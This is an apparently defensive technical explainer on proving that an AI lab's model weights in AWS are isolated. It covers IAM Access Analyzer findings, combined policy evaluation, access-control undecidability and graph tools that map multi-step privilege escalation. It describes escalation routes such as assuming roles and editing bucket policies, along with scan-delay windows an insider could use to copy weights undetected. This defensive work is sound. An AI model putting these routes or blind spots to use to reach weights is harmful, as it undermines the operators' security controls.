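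An organization-wide analyzer suits a central security team because it covers the resources of all the member accounts in a Region and ignores the ordinary sharing between them. AWS's *Amazon IAM Access Analyzer now supports organization-wide analyzers* (2026) recommends it for finding resources that are public or open to other organizations. For the weights account, however, the engineers need to see sharing with the rest of the laboratory, so they can run an account-level analyzer there alongside the organization-wide one. They also need an account-level analyzer to see findings on the S3 console, according to AWS's *Reviewing bucket access using IAM Access Analyzer for S3*.

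The account-level analyzer also examines the trust policy of `reader`. If that policy lets a role in the corporate account assume `reader`, the analyzer reports a separate finding about `reader`. This would alert the laboratory to the indirect route through `reader`.

The laboratory's list of findings will never be empty, because `trainer` belongs to the training account and has permission to upload files. The analyzer reports this access even when the bucket policy is as intended. Each finding includes the principal, the permitted actions and any conditions, as AWS's *ExternalAccessDetails* sets out. The isolation claim therefore holds only if no external finding contains an action that reads the weights, so a finding with only `s3:PutObject` is compatible with it.

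An engineer who has checked the upload finding can archive it, which marks the access as intended. If someone later changes the permission to `s3:*Object`, AWS generates a new finding because the permitted actions have changed. An archive rule, which archives matching findings automatically, is riskier. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer filter keys* shows that a rule can match on the resource and the principal, but not on the action. A rule written to archive the finding about `trainer`'s uploads would therefore also archive the new finding that `trainer` can read. Anyone who relies on the absence of findings should also check the archived ones.

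### Why the owner's side is enough

Access Analyzer ignores the policies in external accounts. If it reports that account 111122223333 can reach a bucket, it has no information about that account's users, roles or service control policies. This may look like a serious omission, but for direct access from another account it is harmless, since both sides must allow the request:

allowed(q) = owner(q) ∧ caller(q)

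The analyzer in effect sets caller(q) to true for every request. If owner(q) is false for every outside read, then allowed(q) is also false, no matter what the outside account's administrator has done or may do later.

Access Analyzer sometimes reports access that nobody can currently use, for instance because the other account has no active roles. AWS accepts this because it protects the other customer's privacy and because it is useful to know about potential access before anyone has it. The second reason is especially strong for model weights, since an administrator in the other account could create a suitable role at any time.

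Working with whole accounts also avoids the missed access in Barnett and colleagues' example, because a finding for account 111 covers every principal in that account, including Ace.

The same shortcut doesn't work for principals inside the weights account, because an identity policy there can grant access by itself. It also doesn't show which people in the training or corporate account could use a grant today. The internal access findings that AWS (2025) introduced in June 2025 address that question.

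The argument works only if the analyzer reads every kind of permission the owner can give. A proof about the bucket policy alone leaves out access control lists. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access*, the external analyzer also reads these lists and access points, which are separate entrances to a bucket with their own policies. For encryption keys, it reads both the key policy and any grants, which also give permission to use a key.

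Resource control policies are less of a problem because they only take access away. Leaving one out of the analysis can produce a false alarm but cannot hide real access. Each finding has a field for the restriction that such a policy imposes. If the field shows that the service failed to evaluate the policy, an engineer has to read the policy.

### What it means if there are no findings

AWS advertises the external analysis as giving "provable security assurance", but its result is narrower than the isolation claim. If the analyzer for the weights account shows no errors and no external finding with a read action, then at the time of the last scan, no permission that it examines gave another customer's principal direct access to read the weights. Several of these qualifications come from limits that AWS documents.

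**Resource types.** The external analyzer covers fifteen types of resource. Besides buckets, keys and roles, these include disk snapshots, container image repositories and EFS shared file systems, all of which could hold a copy of the weights. The analyzer does not cover machine images, which an account can also share with other accounts. It covers some types only partially. For databases in Amazon's RDS service, for example, it examines snapshots but not access configured on the database itself.

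AWS divides its infrastructure into geographical Regions, and an external analyzer examines only the resources in its own Region. AWS's *Manage an IAM Access Analyzer external access analyzer* tells customers to create an analyzer in each Region they want to monitor. If the laboratory copied its weights to a second Region to serve users there and forgot to create another analyzer, the copy could be publicly readable without producing a finding. Roles are an exception because they exist across all Regions. A trust policy that admits an outsider produces a finding in every Region that has an analyzer.

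**Delays.** Findings describe the policies at the last scan, and the delay depends on what has changed.

| Change | Time before the findings reflect it |
|---|---|
| Bucket policy or access control list | Up to 30 minutes |
| Any policy, if the analyzer misses the notification | Up to 24 hours |
| Resource control policy | Up to 24 hours |
| Account-wide setting for S3 Block Public Access | Up to 6 hours |
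| Multi-Region access point | Up to 6 hours |

Half an hour could be enough time to steal the weights, since copying one terabyte at 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes. An insider could open the bucket, let an outside account copy the weights and restore the old policy before the next scan. The analyzer does not read access logs, so it may never report anything. The 24-hour delay matters if the laboratory relies on a resource control policy to block a loose bucket policy, because the findings could stay unchanged for a day after an administrator removed that protection. AWS lets customers rescan a resource on request and preview the effect of a new policy before applying it. A preview helps with honest mistakes, as long as engineers cannot skip it.

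The analyzer reports no findings for AWS service principals or AWS's internal service accounts. These count as outsiders under the isolation claim, so the laboratory must check separately whether a service could read the weights on somebody's behalf.

AWS says that the analyzer considers only condition keys that external users cannot directly influence or that otherwise have an important effect on authorization, such as the caller's organization, network address and VPC. A condition on the name of the caller's software would be a poor basis for a proof, since the caller can supply any name. To remain sound, the analysis must assume that an outsider can satisfy an ignored condition in an allow statement and avoid matching one in a deny statement. This produces extra findings when the ignored condition would in fact have kept outsiders out.

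A bucket's owner can delegate access to an access point that belongs to another account. That account then writes the access point's policy, which the analyzer cannot read. As a precaution, the analyzer reports the bucket as public if Block Public Access is off. If Block Public Access is on, it reports cross-account access instead, though the change can take up to six hours when the customer uses the account-wide setting. The laboratory gets a finding either way, but cannot learn from it which callers the other account's policy admits.

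The analyzer needs permission to read a key's policy. If the key policy allows only the laboratory's own administrator role, the analyzer cannot examine the key and reports an "access denied" error. While that error remains, the absence of other findings does not show that outside accounts lack access to the key. The laboratory can fix this by letting the analyzer's role read the key policy and list the grants, which does not allow it to decrypt anything.

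A result can also become out of date even if the laboratory changes nothing. AWS notes that S3 Block Public Access and Access Analyzer occasionally disagree about whether a bucket is public. If a policy allows everyone an action that S3 does not support, Block Public Access treats the bucket as public because S3 may support that action later. AWS recommends removing such actions from the policy.

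AWS announced a new service, AWS IAM for Agents, at its re:Invent conference in December 2026. It will give every AI agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026). KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that it is not yet clear how the new identities will relate to existing roles and policies, and none of the security launches it describes changes Access Analyzer. If the identities turn out to be ordinary principals within an account, a finding that names the account will already cover them.

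## How several AWS policies are analysed together

An external finding can show that a bucket's owner has given the corporate account access, but not which roles in that account can use it. To identify those roles, a tool has to work out what the bucket's policies, the roles' policies and any organization-level policies allow in combination. Zelkova translates only one policy at a time, but Barnett and colleagues built a tool on top of it that handles several. AWS's internal access findings also take several policies into account.

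### Why separate verdicts are not enough

Running Zelkova on each policy separately and joining the answers with "and" or "or" fails. Barnett and colleagues show why, using three versions of Ace's request to fetch a file from the Photo bucket. Case A has only the bucket policy, case B has only Ace's identity policy, and case C has both. The bucket policy allows Ace's account, 111, without naming Ace.

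| Case | Identity policy's verdict on Ace | Bucket policy's verdict on Ace | Bucket policy's verdict on account 111 | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed | Refuse |
| B | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | Refuse |
| C | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed | Allow |

In both B and C, the identity policy allows Ace's request and the bucket policy does not. Yet AWS refuses the request in B and allows it in C, so no rule that uses only these two verdicts can be right in both cases.

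The two cases differ in whether the bucket policy gives account 111 itself access. Naming an account in the policy delegates the access to that account, and a principal can pass on only access that it has. In A, account 111 has access to the bucket but hasn't passed it on to Ace. In B, the account has no access to pass on. In C, it has access and passes it on to Ace through the identity policy.

A combined analysis also needs three possible verdicts for each policy: allow, implicit deny and explicit deny. Within one account, an allow in the bucket policy is enough if the role's identity policy neither allows nor denies the action, but not if the identity policy explicitly denies it. With only yes or no as verdicts, the identity policy would get a "no" in both cases, and the analysis couldn't distinguish them.

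Another difficulty appears when the question is whether any request at all could succeed. Suppose `trainer`'s identity policy lets it read the weights only from 198.51.100.0/24, while the bucket policy lets it read only from 203.0.113.0/24. Each policy allows some read by `trainer`, so two separate checks would both return "yes". But no address lies in both ranges, and AWS would refuse every read. With I for the identity policy and R for the bucket policy,

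(∃q: I(q)) ∧ (∃q: R(q)) does not imply ∃q: I(q) ∧ R(q)

The tool therefore has to join the formulas before it calls the solver, so that every policy applies to the same request.

### The combined formula

To apply their simplified rule for Ace, Barnett and colleagues evaluate the bucket policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with account 111. An explicit deny in any evaluation overrides the rest. Case C has none, and the formula that goes to the solver is

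("111/Ace" = "111/Ace" ∧ a = "s3:GetObject" ∧ ("Photo/" prefixOf r))
∧ [("111/Ace" = "111" ∧ a = "s3:GetObject") ∨ ("111" = "111" ∧ a = "s3:GetObject")]

The first line comes from the identity policy and the second from the two evaluations of the bucket policy. Since "111/Ace" is not equal to "111", the first alternative on the second line is false. The other alternative holds whenever the action is `s3:GetObject`, so the whole formula reduces to

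a = "s3:GetObject" ∧ ("Photo/" prefixOf r)

Ace can fetch any file in the Photo bucket but can do nothing else there. In case A the first line is false because there is no identity policy, and in case B the second line is false because there is no bucket policy. Neither formula has a solution, which matches AWS's refusal of access in both cases.

### A small language for the order of evaluation

The real engine handles more policy types and more kinds of principal than this. AWS's programmers wrote it for speed, because it makes about one billion authorization decisions per second. A formula translated directly from its code would be hard for people to read and for solvers to handle. The public documentation is easier to read, but it is structured too differently from the code for researchers to check one against the other.

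Barnett and colleagues' tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, uses a small language that sits between the two. A program in this language sets out how the engine combines policies, and calls Zelkova whenever it needs the meaning of a single policy. The researchers can match each line of the program to a line of the engine's code. For case C, the program defines three conditions:

- **AllowI:** the principal is 111/Ace, and the identity policy allows the request.
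- **AllowR:** the bucket policy allows the request with 111/Ace as the principal.
- **AllowDelegateR:** the principal is a role or a user, and the bucket policy allows the request with 111 as the principal.

The result is AllowI ∧ (AllowR ∨ AllowDelegateR), the same rule as before.

The language consists of three specialised tests, the operators "and", "or" and "not", and a way to name intermediate results. One test evaluates a policy for a given principal, action and resource. The other two check the principal's identifier and type, because the engine delegates differently to different types of principal. For example, a role session needs a longer chain of delegation than a role does, and the tool supports these longer chains.

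The translation into a single formula keeps the shared variables consistent across all the Zelkova calls, which prevents the false alarm with the two address ranges. Barnett and colleagues do not publish the details of the translation, and the engine's source code is closed, so outsiders cannot check the translation or the engine.

### How closely the model matches the engine

A proof about the model of AWS's engine is useful only if the engine makes the same decisions as the model. The researchers compared the model with the engine's Java code and with a program they wrote by hand from the public documentation. In each test, they gave all three the same set of policies and one request, then checked whether the decisions matched.

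The researchers generated about 1,500 cases to exercise every path that the engine can take when it combines policies. They built the cases from the possible combinations of policy types, and from whether each policy allows, implicitly denies or explicitly denies the relevant principals. They did not generate policies at random because most would have been meaningless.

The model and the engine agreed in every case. The program based on the documentation missed two edge cases, and AWS has since changed the documentation. One involved `NotPrincipal`, which applies a statement to everyone except the principals it lists. AWS now warns customers not to use it in a deny statement for users or roles that have a permissions boundary. The laboratory could easily make this mistake, since "deny everyone except `reader`" is a natural rule for a weights bucket.

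The tests varied each policy's verdict, but not the many ways to write a policy that produces that verdict. For wildcards, conditions and missing keys, the researchers relied on Zelkova, which AWS had used in production for more than seven years. The tests could therefore miss an error in how Zelkova translates a condition. The agreement in the tests is good evidence, but not proof, that the model combines verdicts correctly.

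A second comparison, with code written by an Amazon security team, supports the same conclusion. The team had used this code to combine identity policies and service control policies before passing them to Zelkova. On 3,819 of the team's requests, the old and new methods gave identical results. The new method took about 100 milliseconds longer on average, but the team switched to it because of the conformance tests and because the team could then include resource policies as well.

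On one million randomly chosen requests from several services, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer had a median response time of 182 milliseconds and answered 99% within 349 milliseconds. Amazon's security team uses it to list every principal that can reach highly sensitive customer data, such as payment and health records. The laboratory wants to know something very similar about its weights. Another team checks proposed service control policies before applying them, to make sure they don't permit access that should never exist or block access that applications need.

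### Internal access findings

AWS launched internal access findings on 17 June 2025, according to Patel and Ivanou in *AWS Partners enhance cloud security with new IAM Access Analyzer internal access*. These findings show which users and roles inside an account or organization can reach a resource the customer selected. To produce them, AWS evaluates five types of policy together: resource policies, identity policies, permissions boundaries, service control policies and resource control policies.

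AWS released its analysis of insiders' access more than five years after the external analyzer. Jeremiah Dunham, who leads the Access Analyzer engineering team, explained why in a conference session transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The policies on the owner's side are enough to determine whether outsiders have access, but for insiders the analyzer also has to collect every identity policy and every limit on it, and analyse them together. Dunham said that this required "new science" and a lot of computation.

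IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer may produce the internal access findings, but this is not confirmed in the paper or the launch announcement. Barnett and colleagues wrote that their next step was to build products that let customers audit who has access to what, but they do not name internal access findings as one of these products. AWS does not name the tool in its announcement. The conformance tests are therefore not direct evidence about the internal analyzer.

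| | External analyzer | Internal analyzer |
|---|---|---|
| What it reports | Outsiders to whom the owner has granted access | Users and roles in the zone that can use the resource |
| Caller's own policies | Ignored | Included |
| Resource types | 15 | 6 |
| Choice of resources | Every supported resource in the zone | Only those the customer selects |
| Updates | Usually within 30 minutes of a policy change | Daily |
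| Price | Free | $9 per resource per month |

AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer internal access analyzer* lists six resource types: ordinary S3 buckets, directory buckets (a kind designed for high performance), two kinds of RDS database snapshot, and tables and streams in DynamoDB, another AWS database. The internal analyzer doesn't cover encryption keys, roles, disk snapshots, container image repositories or EFS file systems. If the training account kept a copy of the weights in a disk snapshot, no internal finding would show who could use the snapshot.

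The customer can select all resources of a given type in an account, or enter the exact identifiers of individual resources. If the customer selects all resources of a type, AWS also monitors new ones. This is safer for the weights account, because someone may later copy the weights to a second bucket. The analyzer accepts a whole bucket, but not a folder or a single file within it.

Monitoring one bucket costs $108 a year, which is negligible for a developer of frontier models. The price matters more to customers who want to monitor everything. The newsletter Last Week in AWS estimated that the feature would raise its writer's monthly bill from $504 to about $1,750, which implies nearly 140 resources. The speakers in the session that Kazuya transcribed recommend using the feature only for the most critical resources, because of both its cost and the large number of findings it produces.

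AWS cannot generate internal findings for an organization with more than 70,000 users and roles combined. An organization with 700 accounts and 100 roles in each would reach that limit. AWS also allows only one organization-level internal analyzer per organization, yet requires an analyzer in every Region the customer wants to monitor. AWS doesn't explain how these two rules work together, so the laboratory should find out whether it can monitor a second Region before it stores weights there.

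### Which roles can read the weights bucket

Suppose the bucket policy has two faults. It gives `trainer` the careless `s3:*Object`, and it lets the whole corporate account read the files, because of a statement that someone added for an audit and forgot. Someone has also created a role called `ops` in the weights account and given it all S3 actions. For a role p in another account of the organization, the rule with all the limits included is

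allow = (no explicit deny) ∧ I(p) ∧ B(p) ∧ SCP(p) ∧ RCP(p) ∧ (R(p) ∨ R(account(p)))

In the results below, I means "the identity policy allows", B means "the permissions boundary allows" and R means "the bucket policy allows". B is also true if the role has no boundary. The results apply when the organization-level policies do not restrict reads.

| Role | Account | Its own policies | Bucket policy | Can it read? |
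|---|---|---|---|---|
| `trainer` | Training | Allow uploads only | Allows reads and uploads | No |
| `it-admin` | Corporate | Allow all S3 actions | Allows reads by the account | Yes |
| `backup` | Corporate | Allow reads from every bucket, but a boundary limits it to the backup bucket | Allows reads by the account | No |
| `helpdesk` | Corporate | Allow no S3 actions | Allows reads by the account | No |
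| `reader` | Weights | Allow reads | Allows reads | Yes |
| `ops` | Weights | Allow all S3 actions | Does not mention it | Yes |

An organization-level internal analyzer should report that `it-admin`, `reader` and `ops` can read the weights. Each finding lists the principal, the account that owns the principal and the permitted actions, according to AWS's *InternalAccessDetails*. The laboratory can therefore search for findings with a read action and an account other than the weights account. The finding for `it-admin` matches, so the isolation claim appears to be false.

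It may still be true, because the key that encrypts the weights has its own policy. If that policy does not let `it-admin` decrypt, the read fails. The internal analyzer doesn't examine encryption keys, so an engineer would have to check the key's policy separately. The laboratory should remove the corporate statement in any case.

The finding for `ops` is consistent with the isolation claim, but an engineer reading only the bucket policy would have missed it. In the session that Kazuya transcribed, the presenters showed a similar case. Their internal analyzer reported that a test user could open a sensitive bucket, because one of the presenters had given that user full S3 access and forgotten about it.

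In practice, the list would probably be longer than three roles. h-ashisan (2025), in *Tokyo_reInforce_2025_recap_iam_access_analyzer*, tried the analyzer on one account and reported that it produces too many findings unless both the resource and identity policies are restrictive. Many of these findings involved service-linked roles, which AWS services own and use inside a customer's account. h-ashisan suggests archiving these automatically. For a weights bucket, someone should read them before they are archived, since they show some of the access by AWS services that the external analyzer does not report.

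### External and internal findings together

The internal list omits `trainer`, even though the bucket policy lets it read. If an administrator in the training account later added `s3:GetObject` to `trainer`'s identity policy, the internal analyzer would report the new access only after its next daily scan. An external analyzer whose zone of trust is the weights account reports the bucket policy's permission before any such change.

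Finding nothing with the external analyzer is therefore stronger evidence that no other account has direct access than finding nothing with the internal one, which may show only that no role can currently use the owner's grant. If the laboratory could run only one analyzer, it should choose the external one at account level.

The internal findings help the security team decide how urgent a fault is. The internal list includes `it-admin`, so the team knows to investigate that role's activity first.

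Comparing the two lists can also reveal errors. A role in another account needs a grant from the bucket's owner, so every internal finding about such a role should have a matching account-level external finding. If `it-admin` appears in the internal list but the external list has no finding for the corporate account, one of the lists is out of date or wrong.

AWS says that external and internal findings together provide a comprehensive analysis of all possible access to a resource when both analyzers have the same zone of trust. If the zones differ, both analyzers can miss the same access. Suppose a central security team runs an external analyzer for the whole organization, while the weights team runs an internal analyzer for its own account. The external analyzer leaves out `it-admin` because the role belongs to the organization. The internal analyzer leaves it out because an account-level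 analyzer evaluates only the users and roles in that account. Neither report shows access from the corporate account, although `it-admin` can read the weights.

The reverse combination, with an external analyzer for the weights account and an internal one for the organization, has no such gap. It reports access from the corporate account twice, which does no harm. But the weights team cannot set up both analyzers by itself, because the organization-level one must be created from the organization's management account or a delegated administrator account.

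An organization-level internal analyzer also gives more precise results. According to AWS, an account-level internal analyzer reports that organization-level policies exist but doesn't apply them. It could list a role as able to read the weights even though a resource control policy blocks the read.

Either list is incomplete if it contains an error finding. AWS issues one when it cannot finish analysing a resource, or one principal's access to one resource. If it failed to analyse `it-admin`'s access to the weights bucket, the internal list would contain an error instead of the access finding, and a filter that shows only read access could hide that error. Internal findings name only users and roles, so they apparently omit an account's root user. An external finding that names the whole corporate account also covers its root user.

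### Roles that somebody else can assume

The trust policy of `reader` might let an engineer in the corporate account assume the role. The internal analyzer reports that `reader` can read the weights, but it is less clear whether it would also report the engineer. AWS writes that internal findings show complex access paths, where a principal gains access through both identity policies and resource policies. A role trust policy is a resource policy, so this description could include the engineer.

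Other details in the documentation suggest that internal findings do not cover the principals that can assume a listed role. AWS's reference shows no field for them in an internal finding, and AWS includes role trust policies in external analysis only. According to AWS's *InternalAccessAnalysisRuleCriteria*, the programming interface accepts "role" as a resource type, but "role" is not among the types that internal analyzers currently support. The documentation therefore does not establish that a finding covers principals who could assume the role, and the laboratory should treat them as not covered. An engineer could test this by creating a corporate role that can assume `reader` but has no S3 permissions, and checking whether it appears in the findings after the next scan.

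If both analyzers use the whole organization as their zone of trust, the internal one lists `reader` as an ordinary role in the weights account, and the external one does not report the trust policy because the engineer belongs to the organization. Neither reports that someone in the corporate account can obtain the weights in two requests. An external analyzer whose zone is the weights account does report the trust policy. The laboratory can then compare its findings with the internal list to identify any role that can read the weights and that a principal outside the account can assume. Such a role lets that principal read the weights despite the isolation claim.

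## Access in several steps and the tools that map it as a graph

If the trust policy of `reader` admits an engineer in the corporate account, she can assume the role and download the weights as an insider. Comparing the account-level external findings with the internal ones reveals this route but can miss a slightly longer one.

Suppose the weights account also has a role called `deployer`, which sets up storage. It can edit the bucket policy and use the encryption key, but it has no permission to read files. In the corporate account, the system that builds the laboratory's software runs as a role called `build`, which can assume `deployer`. Anyone who controls `build` can therefore assume `deployer`, add a statement to the bucket policy that lets `deployer` read files, and download the weights. The external analyzer reports that `build` can assume `deployer`, but an engineer who looks only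 for roles with read permission would consider the finding harmless.

A deny statement that blocks every read from outside the weights account stops neither route, because `reader` and `deployer` both belong to that account. `deployer` could also delete the statement.

### Finding everyone who can reach the weights

Indirect access can be represented with a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). Each node is a principal, and an edge x → y means that x can get y's access to the weights with one request that AWS allows. For example, x might assume y, create new credentials for y, or edit a policy to give itself y's access. A principal has indirect access if a chain of edges leads from it to a principal that can read the weights directly.

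The laboratory's graph has five nodes:

| Principal | Account | What it can do | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reader` | Weights | Read the weights | None needed |
| `deployer` | Weights | Edit the bucket policy and use the key | `deployer` → `reader` |
| `engineer` | Corporate | Assume `reader` | `engineer` → `reader` |
| `build` | Corporate | Assume `deployer` | `build` → `deployer` |
| `trainer` | Training | Upload files | None |

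To find everyone with access, begin with the principals that can read directly and work backwards:

R₀ = {x : x can read the weights in one request}

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {x : x → y for some y in Rₖ}

1. **Start.** Only `reader` can read directly, so R₀ = {`reader`}.
2. **First round.** `engineer` can become `reader`, and `deployer` can give itself the same access. R₁ = {`reader`, `engineer`, `deployer`}.
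3. **Second round.** `build` can become `deployer`. R₂ = {`reader`, `engineer`, `deployer`, `build`}.
4. **Third round.** `trainer` has no edge to any of these four, so nothing changes and the algorithm stops.

The final set contains two principals from outside the weights account, `engineer` and `build`, so the stronger isolation claim is false. The laboratory has to cut both routes, which it can do by removing `engineer` from the trust policy of `reader` and stopping `build` from assuming `deployer`. Some role must still be able to edit the bucket policy, but no outside principal should be able to reach that role.

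The algorithm always stops, because every round except the last adds at least one principal. When it stops, no principal outside the final set has a chain of any length leading into the set. If one did, the chain would have to enter the set somewhere, and the algorithm would have added the principal just before that point.

Whether an edge exists depends on whether the policies allow a single request, so the methods for combining policies apply here too. A single node can represent all unrelated customers if the laboratory assumes, as the external analyzer does, that those customers' own policies allow everything.

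Working backwards one edge at a time can miss a route that needs two identities. Suppose `deployer` could not use the encryption key, while another role, `auditor`, could use the key but not read the bucket. Neither role alone could get the weights, but an attacker who could assume both could use `deployer` to give `auditor` read access to the bucket, then read the weights as `auditor`. To find this route, a tool has to start from the attacker and record all the access the attacker gains along the way.

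Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, describe a detector that works forwards in this way, adding each newly acquired permission to the attacker's total until the attacker has the target permission or can gain nothing more. This total can overstate what the attacker can do, because AWS checks each request against the permissions of the identity that makes it. An attacker therefore cannot combine one role's permission to fetch a file with another role's permission to decrypt it in the same request.

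### The general question is undecidable

The backward algorithm works on a fixed list of principals, but in a real cloud, principals can create new ones, which makes the problem much harder. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every access control system, whether a right can leak.

Their model is a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A system has a fixed set of commands that change the table. A command first checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a short sequence of basic operations: entering or deleting a right, or creating or destroying a subject or object. With M for the table, the command that lets a file's owner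 share it is

if own ∈ M[owner, file] then enter read into M[friend, file]

A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. The table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it.

The proof shows that such a table can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape and owns the subject that represents the next square. Its rights to itself record the symbol on that square and whether the machine is there. The commands change these rights as the machine would change its tape, and they create another subject whenever the machine needs more tape. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Since no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether this will happen, none can decide safety for every table and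 set of commands.

Harrison and colleagues also showed that for some individual systems, no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting table, though it may still be possible to prove that a particular table is safe. They concluded that people who verify operating systems have to work on restricted or individual cases.

Several restrictions make the question decidable. One is to let each command perform only one basic operation, but this is unrealistic because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two. If no command can create anything, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, like the general problem of wildcards in AWS policies. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, contrasts the 1976 proof with a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the same year. Safety in that system can be decided in time proportional to the system's size.

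Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper, one of them in the proof about single-operation commands. The proof assumed that deletions could be ignored, but under the 1976 paper's definition a right can leak when somebody deletes it and enters it again in the same cell. Tripunitara and Li corrected the proof, and its conclusion still holds. They also argued that it makes more sense to ask whether a right can appear where it was absent at the start. The isolation claim is about whether particular subjects, the outsiders, can get the read right to a particular object, the weights. Tripunitara and Li proved that even this narrower question, about one subject and one object, is undecidable in the general model.

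Before testing whether a right can leak, one has to decide whom to trust. The owner of a file can always give others access to it, so Harrison and colleagues suggested removing trustworthy subjects from the table first. The laboratory needs a similar assumption, because an administrator of the weights account could open the bucket to anyone. The backward algorithm treats insiders as trustworthy, so it counts what outsiders can do by taking control of an administrator, but not what an administrator might willingly do for them.

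### Why a snapshot stays computable

Graph tools avoid undecidability by analysing a snapshot with fixed lists of principals and edge types. They can also assume that an attacker never loses access once gained, so the set of reachable principals never shrinks and is limited to those on the list.

An analysis that uses a fixed list of principals can miss attacks that create new principals. *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) gives an example in which one department's administrator role can create and change any role in the department except itself. A bucket policy lets only another department's roles read the files and explicitly denies everyone else. An attacker who controls the administrator role creates a new role, gives it broad storage permissions and assumes it. The attacker then deletes the bucket policy and reads the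 files. A graph built only from the original snapshot would have no node for the new role and could miss this attack. One remedy, which Shevrin and Margalit use, is to add a few placeholder roles for the attacker to create. Another is to treat anyone who can create roles and grant them permissions as an administrator of the account.

The example also shows that an attacker may need to remove a deny statement. Shevrin and Margalit note that an attacker may also give up one permission to gain another, for instance by attaching a policy that contains both allows and denies. An analyst can handle this in a graph by assuming that anyone who can edit a policy gets all the access it could grant and escapes all its denies. This assumption may exaggerate the attacker's power, but it doesn't hide an attack.

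Shevrin and Margalit instead track the changes. Their program records the state of every policy and the identities the attacker controls, and builds a logical formula that describes the possible attacks of a given length. Any solution to the formula lists the attacker's steps. If there is no solution, the program tries attacks that are one step longer. This technique, called bounded model checking, can include an extra test that sometimes proves that longer attacks don't exist. The researchers left that test out because they wanted to find attacks.

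They tried the program on a large financial institution's pre-production organization, which had about 100 accounts averaging around 300 IAM resources each. The security team ran 141 queries, 99 of which found at least one way to reach the target. About 60% of the routes found had a single step, and some of those were intended access. The researchers estimated that about half of all findings needed fixing. One fault was a deny statement that somebody had apparently copied from another account without changing the account number, so it protected nothing in its new account.

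The other 42 queries found no attack within ten steps. Shevrin and Margalit report that the targets were unreachable, but a search limited to ten steps does not prove this. The backward algorithm can give the laboratory the proof it needs, because it rules out chains of every length once the set stops growing.

The program was fast enough for a daily check. In single accounts with 200 to 700 resources, its fastest version found planted attacks of up to five steps in less than 40 seconds. It took 389 seconds to find a two-step attack across the 80 largest accounts. A version in which the solver handled strings directly reached the 20-minute limit with only 20 accounts. The faster version computes in advance which names match which patterns, so the solver handles only true/false values.

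### The open-source tools

PMapper (Principal Mapper) is the open-source tool closest to the algorithm above. Its nodes are users and roles, and an edge means that one can act as another. According to *Principal Mapper (PMapper)*, a notice on the forum of the hacker conference DEF CON, PMapper predicts whether AWS would allow a request by running its own simulator on the user's computer. The simulator handles service control policies and session policies. PMapper marks a user or role as an administrator if it can effectively perform any action on any resource, and it reports privilege escalation when a user or role that isn't an administrator can reach one that is.

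This standard report is too narrow for the weights account. `reader` can only fetch and decrypt the weights, so it is not an administrator, and the report may not list `engineer` → `reader` as an escalation. The laboratory should instead ask who can fetch the weights, directly or through other principals.

awspx also draws access as a graph, but includes resources and policies as well as principals. Turning policy text into edges is awkward, as Security Risk Advisors' *Pruning Garden Paths in AWS with Neph* explains. A single pattern such as `ec2:Describe*` stands for almost 200 actions, and a wildcard for the resource may stand for everything in the account. A graph that shows them all separately soon becomes too large to read. ramimac.me's *An AWS IAM Security Tooling Reference [2024]* (2024) lists awspx as unmaintained. This is a serious drawback because AWS keeps adding services, and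 each can bring new ways for one principal to gain another's access.

Cartography has a broader purpose. The software directory Katalogu describes it as a tool from Lyft that copies data from AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and GitHub into a graph database. A laboratory can use it to find out which accounts, machines and identities it has and how they are connected. That inventory can help engineers find a forgotten copy of the weights, but a connection in the graph does not show that AWS would allow a request. Google's own policy analyzer can follow one kind of edge, in which a principal impersonates a service account.

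BloodHound, from the security company SpecterOps, maps routes through Microsoft's identity systems, and its AzureHound component collects the data from Azure. The nodes include users, groups and applications, and the edges include group membership and the power to reset a password. BloodHound can matter even if the weights are in AWS, because if the laboratory's staff sign in to AWS through a Microsoft directory, someone who can add himself to the right group there may be able to act as `engineer`. A graph of AWS policies alone would not include the change of group.

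IAMSpy instead uses the solver Z3. According to Shevrin and Margalit, it models how AWS evaluates policies and determines whether an action is permitted on a resource. It doesn't model how one request changes what the next one can do, so it could decide whether a single edge in the graph exists but not follow a chain of edges.

In 2021, the *IAM Vulnerable* project from the security company Bishop Fox compared how four tools treat the details of AWS policies. Two of them were PMapper and awspx. The other two, Cloudsplaining, a policy scanner from Salesforce, and Pacu, a framework from Rhino Security Labs for simulating attacks on AWS, look for known dangerous combinations of permissions.

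| | PMapper 1.1.3 | awspx 1.3.4 | Cloudsplaining 0.4.5 | Pacu 1.1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows paths of several steps | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Considers the roles that services use | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Respects limits on which resources a permission covers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Applies a deny in the same policy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Applies a deny in another policy | Yes | No | No | Yes |
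| Applies conditions | No | No | No | No |
| Applies service control policies | Yes | No | No | No |

These versions are old, so the laboratory should check how its chosen version behaves before relying on the table. A small test account is enough. An engineer can create one role that should have access and another that a deny should block, then see whether the tool distinguishes them.

### Missing edges and ignored denies

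A missing edge type can hide real access, which is the opposite of what an ignored deny does. Suppose a tool has no edge for editing a bucket policy. In the five-node graph, `deployer` → `reader` disappears, and the algorithm finds only `reader` and `engineer`. The laboratory removes `engineer` from the trust policy, runs the tool again and finds no outsider. It concludes that the weights are isolated, although `build` can still read them after two steps.

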